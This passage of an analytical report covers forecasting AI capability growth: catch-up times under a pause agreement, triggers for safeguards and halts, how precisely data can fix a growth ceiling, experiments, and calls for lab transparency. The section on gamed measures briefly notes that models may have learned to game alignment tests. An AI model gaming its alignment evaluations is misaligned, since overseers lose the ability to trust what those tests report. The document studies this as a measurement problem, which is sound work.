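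If both countries agree to pause, each can still cheat by advancing in secret. Inspectors have to discover this early enough for the other country to respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme in the country that is behind could catch up with the leader's paused level in less and less time. This catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. The shorter it gets, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. In the main example, this happens when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months.

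| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The AI Futures Project's long-term plan includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long as the best case in the table. According to Gan, countries could extend cooperation with cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments. The exact number of months means little, because Gan assumed the countries' payoffs instead of estimating them, and the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. More generally, the ability to advance AI capability can keep growing while capability itself is frozen, though it would grow more slowly if investment slowed.

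Gan also finds that national rules meant to reduce risk can increase it if the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up to a highly capable system. Reserving minimum shares of computing power spreads the delay more evenly.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

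The consequences of bad timing depend on the shape of progress. Suppose a laboratory sets its trigger at 149 hours, expecting a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. In the worst case, its safeguards are ready 13.5 months after a system passes the trigger.

| Growth after the trigger | Months until 2,000 hours | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 15% shorter | 11 | 2.5 months late |
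| Exponential | 13.5 | Just in time |
| Logistic, ceiling 4,000 hours | 16 | Almost 3 months early |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 hours | Never | Not needed |

On the superexponential curve, the laboratory could avoid the danger by halting development at 2,000 hours for 2.5 months. If it carried on, its systems would be 2.5 times past the danger level by the time the safeguards were ready.

Whether to halt depends on the relative costs. Let C be the cost of a month's unnecessary halt, D the cost of a month's development beyond the danger level without safeguards, and p the probability that the system is beyond that level. Halting is better if

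p > C/(C + D).

If D is nine times C, the laboratory should halt at a probability above 10%. In the example, a laboratory that cannot measure the horizon well enough might have to rely only on the odds of each shape. Twelve months after the trigger, only the superexponential curve has passed 2,000 hours. If that curve has a probability of 30%, halting is worthwhile when D is more than 2.3 times C. Anyone who thinks the danger includes an irreversible loss of control will put D far higher than that.

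A company loses least from an unnecessary halt to training when progress is levelling off. At 90% of the ceiling, growth has slowed to a tenth of its original rate, so the company misses little progress by waiting and can keep selling its existing models. Under exponential growth with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it forgoes a 21% gain for each month it waits. Under superexponential growth it forgoes more, and a rival that continues gains more ground, but the danger of continuing also rises fastest. The case against halting is therefore strongest when growth is fast, rivals won't stop, and the extra time would produce little useful safety research.

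Building a safeguard costs much less than halting development, so a laboratory should use a separate trigger for each. The trigger for building has to allow for both T and S, which makes it very sensitive to the shape. It should be set at 149 hours if growth is exponential, but at 59 hours if each doubling takes 15% less time than the last. The laboratory can use the lower figure, because starting early wastes at most the cost of the safeguard.

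The trigger for halting if safeguards are not ready only has to allow for growth between tests. With monthly tests, it should be about 1,650 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about 1,410 hours if the doubling time has shortened to two months by then. The shape of progress makes little difference to this trigger. A twofold error in the measured horizon matters much more, because allowing for it would halve either figure.

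## What would make the shape identifiable sooner?

A laboratory that knew which curve AI progress was following could set its triggers with much more confidence. To find out sooner, it could measure more precisely, measure more models, or deliberately change something and see how that affects progress. It could also wait, which costs no money and improves the estimate surprisingly quickly.

### How precisely early data can fix a ceiling

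Raising the ceiling K of a logistic curve by 1% raises the current level y by at most y/K percent. When y is a tenth of K, the increase is at most 0.1%.

An analyst has to work backwards from the measured level to the ceiling, which magnifies any error. Let q be the share of the ceiling that growth has reached, and s the error of one measurement, expressed as the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the level. An error of s in the level becomes an error of at least s/q in the logarithm of the ceiling. Averaging n independent measurements near q divides this by √n:

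standard error of log K ≥ s/(q√n).

This is the best case, in which the analyst already knows the growth rate and the starting level exactly.

If, for example, s = 0.5, q = 0.1 and n = 16, the standard error is 0.5/(0.1 × 4) = 1.25, which is a factor of about 3.5. (METR's two intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 imply values of 0.62 and 0.37 for s.) If the time horizon is 40 hours and its ceiling is 400 hours, one standard error in each direction covers ceilings from about 115 to 1,400 hours. The lowest of these is less than a working month, and the highest is most of a working year.

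| Change | Standard error of log K | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Halve the error of each measurement | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| Take 64 measurements instead of 16 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| Wait one doubling time, then take 16 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

Waiting helps slightly less than the other two because logistic growth has already begun to slow, so the level rises to 18% of the ceiling rather than 20%. At the present pace, one doubling takes three to four months, and few evaluators could quadruple their measurements in that time.

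Real records are much less informative than this example because most of their models are old and far below any ceiling. Suppose 16 models arrive one doubling time apart and the last is at a tenth of the ceiling. The standard error is 4.3 if the analyst knows the growth rate and starting level, and 6.3 if the analyst has to estimate them. An error of 6.3 is a factor of more than 500, so the record contains practically no information about the ceiling. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the newest models share, such as a wrong length for the longest tasks.

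Telling exponential from superexponential growth requires detecting a change in the growth rate. With n measurements at equal intervals over T months, the standard error of the change across the whole period is roughly

27s/(T√n).

Sixteen measurements over a year, again with s = 0.5, give an error of 0.28 a month. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows at only 0.19 a month, so a year of such data could not distinguish a steady growth rate from one that had doubled. Two years of data at the same density would reduce the error to 0.10. A longer record helps only if the rate changes smoothly, and a trend break can look like gradual acceleration.

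Waiting has already settled one question of this kind. METR's original report said that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the January 2026 update confirmed the faster trend, at about 3.5 months. Anyone who relied on the older figure of seven months would have expected the horizon to grow by a factor of 2.7 in the ten months between the two publications, whereas a 3.5-month doubling time gives a factor of 7.2.

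### Changing something on purpose

Better measurement may not be enough. Castro and colleagues got widely varying forecasts even from simulated epidemic data with no noise. Experimenters can also disturb the system and see how it responds.

Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, worked out how to choose the disturbance. Their main example is a population of cells that grows logistically and also loses cells at a death rate δ:

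dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K) − δC.

Even unlimited, accurate data on undisturbed growth can determine only two combinations of the three parameters, r − δ and K(1 − δ/r). For example, a population with r = 0.45, δ = 0.15 and K = 3,900 grows exactly like one with r = 0.3, no deaths and K = 2,600. Both level off at 2,600 cells per square millimetre.

Suppose the experimenter lowers K by 1,200, for example by giving the cells less food. The first population levels off at 1,800 and the second at 1,400. Speeding up cell division would also separate the two curves. But adding a toxin that raises both death rates by the same amount would be useless, because they would remain identical.

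The experimenter also has to know how the disturbance acts. If the poorer food lowers K by the same percentage in both populations, instead of by the same number of cells, the populations stay identical. A toxin that raises the death rate by a percentage separates them, since only one population already has deaths. Liu and colleagues warn that a disturbance with unknown effects merely adds unknowns.

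Timing matters as much as the choice of disturbance. The best way to separate the two populations was to leave them alone until they reached roughly half their ceiling, then lower K as far as possible. Switching the disturbance fully on and off worked almost as well as adjusting it continuously. In a related test, Liu and colleagues tried to estimate all three parameters from one simulated 25-hour experiment. Lowering K by 200 for ten hours was enough if done in the middle but not at the start, because K has little effect on early growth.

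Early experiments can reveal what the growth rate of AI capability depends on, which bears on whether growth will accelerate. They can reveal little about the ceiling on capability, because nobody knows how to lower it, and changing a distant ceiling would have almost no visible effect anyway.

In the earlier equation for the feedback loop, research output depends on labour L and experiment compute X as L^a × X^(1−a). If a company quadruples both, output quadruples whatever the value of a, so a can't be estimated from ordinary expansion. The company could estimate it by halving the computing power of some randomly chosen teams while leaving their staff and AI tools unchanged. Those teams' output would fall by 37% if a is one third and by 21% if it is two thirds. A larger a makes the loop stronger, so the result would change the estimated odds of sustained acceleration.

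*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. If they published when they slowed it and by how much, analysts could estimate how much recent progress depended on reinforcement learning. The 2024 speed-up in AI progress is harder to interpret because several things changed within a few months. Epoch AI lists more computing power used when models answer, heavier reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning.

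### Measurements that would separate the shapes

The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Measurement | What it would help to tell apart | Time to a first result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that do not run out at the top | Logistic growth and exponential growth on a test that has become too easy | Months to more than a year |
| More human timings of long tasks | Exponential and superexponential growth | At least as long as the tasks take |
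| Results from unreleased models | A one-time jump and lasting acceleration | Days, if a company agrees |
| Computing power, staff and other inputs | Logistic growth and a slower exponential | Days, if a company agrees |
| Controlled trials of AI's effect on research | Superexponential growth and a speed-up that settles into a faster exponential | Several months |
| Experiments with fixed computing power | Superexponential growth from better methods and exponential growth from rising investment | Several months |

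#### Longer tasks and more human timings

Longer tasks take more work to prepare because evaluators have to find out how long people need for them. Timing three people on each of ten year-long tasks would take 30 person-years of work and at least one calendar year. At the present pace, the best AI systems would reach tasks that take people a working year in about 20 months. Evaluators could save time by using records of finished projects, although these rarely show exactly how many hours people worked. They could also use tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible, but they would then have to decide how much capability a gain in speed represents.

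Extra timings help most on the longest tasks. If one person's time is typically off by a factor of three, the geometric mean of four people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. That would make it easier to tell whether an apparent change in growth rate is real. But timing more people can't make up for a test having only a handful of long tasks.

#### Unreleased models

If a company's best internal model is one doubling ahead of its public models, seeing the internal results is as useful as waiting one doubling time. Unreleased models at Anthropic have already helped METR rule out the possibility that a single jump fully explains faster progress.

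Extra models are not always independent evidence, though. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models on METR's chart had the same dates as public ones, and inferred that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on METR's trend. Counting each pair as two independent measurements would overstate the precision of the result.

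#### Inputs

Comparing growth in capability with growth in computing power can help explain a slowdown, which a chart of capability against time cannot do. If both slow together, progress may continue as a slower exponential. If capability slows while computing power keeps growing at the old rate, returns are diminishing and a ceiling is more likely. The same comparison works for a speed-up, and METR used it to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of one at Anthropic.

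Epidemiology provides some evidence that measuring more quantities helps. Karami and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to new cases alone, then added the numbers of infectious and recovered people. The additional data substantially improved their estimates of how fast people became infectious and how fast they recovered. They caution that a narrow interval can still miss the true value, so analysts should check how often their intervals contain it.

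Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. It includes figures for Anthropic itself. The first and third bear directly on the feedback loop, but the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of speed. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work, does it instantly, and leaves the rest unchanged. Research then speeds up by a factor of

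1/(1 − f).

If AI does 90% of the work, the estimated speed-up is a factor of 10, and at 95% it is a factor of 20. As AI's share grows, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the estimated speed-up. The real speed-up could be much smaller if AI does the easy tasks and people still spend most of their time on the hard ones.

#### Controlled trials

The company could measure the speed-up by randomly assigning research tasks to people with or without AI help and comparing how long the tasks took. This would not rely on shares or on staff's estimates of their own productivity.

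Suppose the natural logarithm of task times has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With 100 tasks, half of them done with AI, the standard error of the logarithm of the speed-up is 0.2, which is small enough to easily distinguish a twofold speed-up from a fourfold one. But the shape of progress depends on smaller differences. In the earlier example, growth accelerates on its own if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies research labour by more than 2.25. To tell a factor of 2 from a factor of 2.5, the company would need two trials of about 800 tasks each, one before the doubling and one after it.

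Such trials could exaggerate the benefit of AI, because people who have grown used to it may be unusually slow without it. A trial with set tasks would also miss gains from running many more experiments, and it could not show whether AI chooses good research directions. And a company that believes AI doubles its pace will be reluctant to ban it from hundreds of tasks.

#### Experiments with fixed computing power

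If researchers train old and new designs with the same computing power, any improvement must come from better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) did this with a model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two and tested those models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

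With 10^19 operations per training run, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Repeating the experiment every year with the same number of operations would show whether methods are improving faster each year, apart from any gains from larger computing budgets.

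The results are harder to apply to the largest models, whose training runs use millions of times as much computing power. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit more from carefully selected data. They also note that many new designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot detect.

Their finding is compatible with either a slowdown or a speed-up. Progress could stall if developers run out of useful text and artificial text proves a poor substitute, although Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this. Progress from better data might also accelerate, because, as Ryan Greenblatt observed, AI researchers could test many improvements in data automatically.

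A longer series of results comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. METR classified the improvements by whether they came from people or AI agents. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026), some deep ideas appeared late, including one at the 58th record. This is modest evidence that good ideas do not all come early. But the contest lists only successful ideas, and AI agents may have taken some of theirs from published work. Very large models may also respond differently to the same ideas.

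### What outsiders want laboratories to publish

Laboratories already have much of this data. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about their training processes and the capabilities of their internal models, including those they never release. Cotra also called on other companies to follow OpenAI in publishing loss figures. Mowshowitz agreed and argued that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because how they change from model to model within each company matters most. Anthropic published its loss curve soon afterwards and, according to oaoage, plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

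Naam wants companies to compete in publishing what the public needs to judge progress independently. He treats OpenAI's data on real work inside the company as the standard, says Google appears to be following, and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. In-house data would show whether benchmark gains carry over to actual research, as they must for the feedback loop to occur.

The gaps in Davidson's analysis suggest which data would be useful, though he doesn't formally request any. Figures on hiring and experiment compute would show whether these inputs could explain Anthropic's faster progress. METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted, would help show whether limited computing power is likely to halt the acceleration.

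In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) makes the simplest request, which is for companies to publish how much computing power they used to train each model. Companies know this figure and could release it immediately, whereas a system for reporting security incidents might take time to set up. Outsiders could then plot loss against training compute, as Raschka wanted.

Companies withhold data mainly because of competition. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures give rivals a clearer picture of its position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. METR recognises this drawback and adds that a duty to disclose risks could discourage companies from looking for them. It therefore suggests sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

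Limited sharing is better than none, but it leaves everyone else relying on judgements they cannot examine. Cotra argues that public evidence is necessary for developing sound standards because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of 2 but left out the private version's statement that a higher figure was plausible.

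Companies could often publish ratios instead of raw values and still make it possible to judge the shape of progress. Publishing how much loss and training compute changed from one model to the next would reveal less about a company's methods than publishing the full data. It would still reveal the company's pace, so some competitive concern would remain.

### New methods and gamed measures

Even a precise estimate of a ceiling may apply only to the current method of building AI. Propellers limited the air speed record, for example, until jets replaced them. Better measurements can show that a method is nearing its limit, but not when researchers will find a new method, so a planner should keep some probability on one being found.

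Measures can also become less reliable once companies have a reason to influence them. Developers can change training in the ways Kaplan warned about, and oaoage notes that they can also shift their loss figures by changing the format of the test text. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game tests of alignment.

Gaming a measure can change the apparent shape of progress. Suppose a limit on how low a model's loss can go takes effect, and companies adjust their training so that measured loss looks worse. The curve would flatten even if their models kept improving at the same rate, and an analyst might mistake this for a plateau. Models may also improve faster on a benchmark that companies use in advertising than on other work, which would make progress look faster than it is. Evaluators can reduce both problems by keeping some tests secret, comparing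 several measures, and leaving at least one measure out of any rule or advertisement.

### When is a measurement worth paying for?

A measurement helps planning only if its result could change a decision and arrives before that decision has to be made. Its value is how much it improves the expected outcome of that decision.

Suppose a laboratory needs a safeguard by the time AI can do year-long tasks, which is about 14 months away on the superexponential curve and 20 months on the exponential one. The normal plan takes 20 months. A crash plan takes 12 but costs one extra unit of money. If the laboratory chooses the normal plan and growth is superexponential, the safeguard will be late, causing harm worth five units. The laboratory assigns a 30% probability to superexponential growth and 70% to exponential growth.

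Without further evidence, the crash plan is better, because its loss is 1 and the normal plan's expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A measurement can help only by showing that the crash plan is unnecessary. The laboratory has two months to find out before the crash plan must begin.

| Measurement | Expected loss | Value of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| Right 57% of the time, within two months | 1 | 0 |
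| Right 75% of the time, within two months | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Always right, within two months | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Always right, but only after a year | 1 | 0 |

The measurement that is right 57% of the time is worthless for this decision. If it indicates exponential growth, the probability of superexponential growth falls only from 30% to 24%. The normal plan would still have an expected loss of 1.2, so the laboratory would choose the crash plan whatever the result.

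Data that companies already hold are the most likely to arrive within two months. A controlled trial might be ready in time for a later decision, such as whether to slow development. Timing people on year-long tasks would take too long for this laboratory, but it could still be worthwhile for a funder choosing between three-year and ten-year research projects. That funder mainly needs to know whether growth will level off, and can change later grants if the evidence takes a year to arrive.
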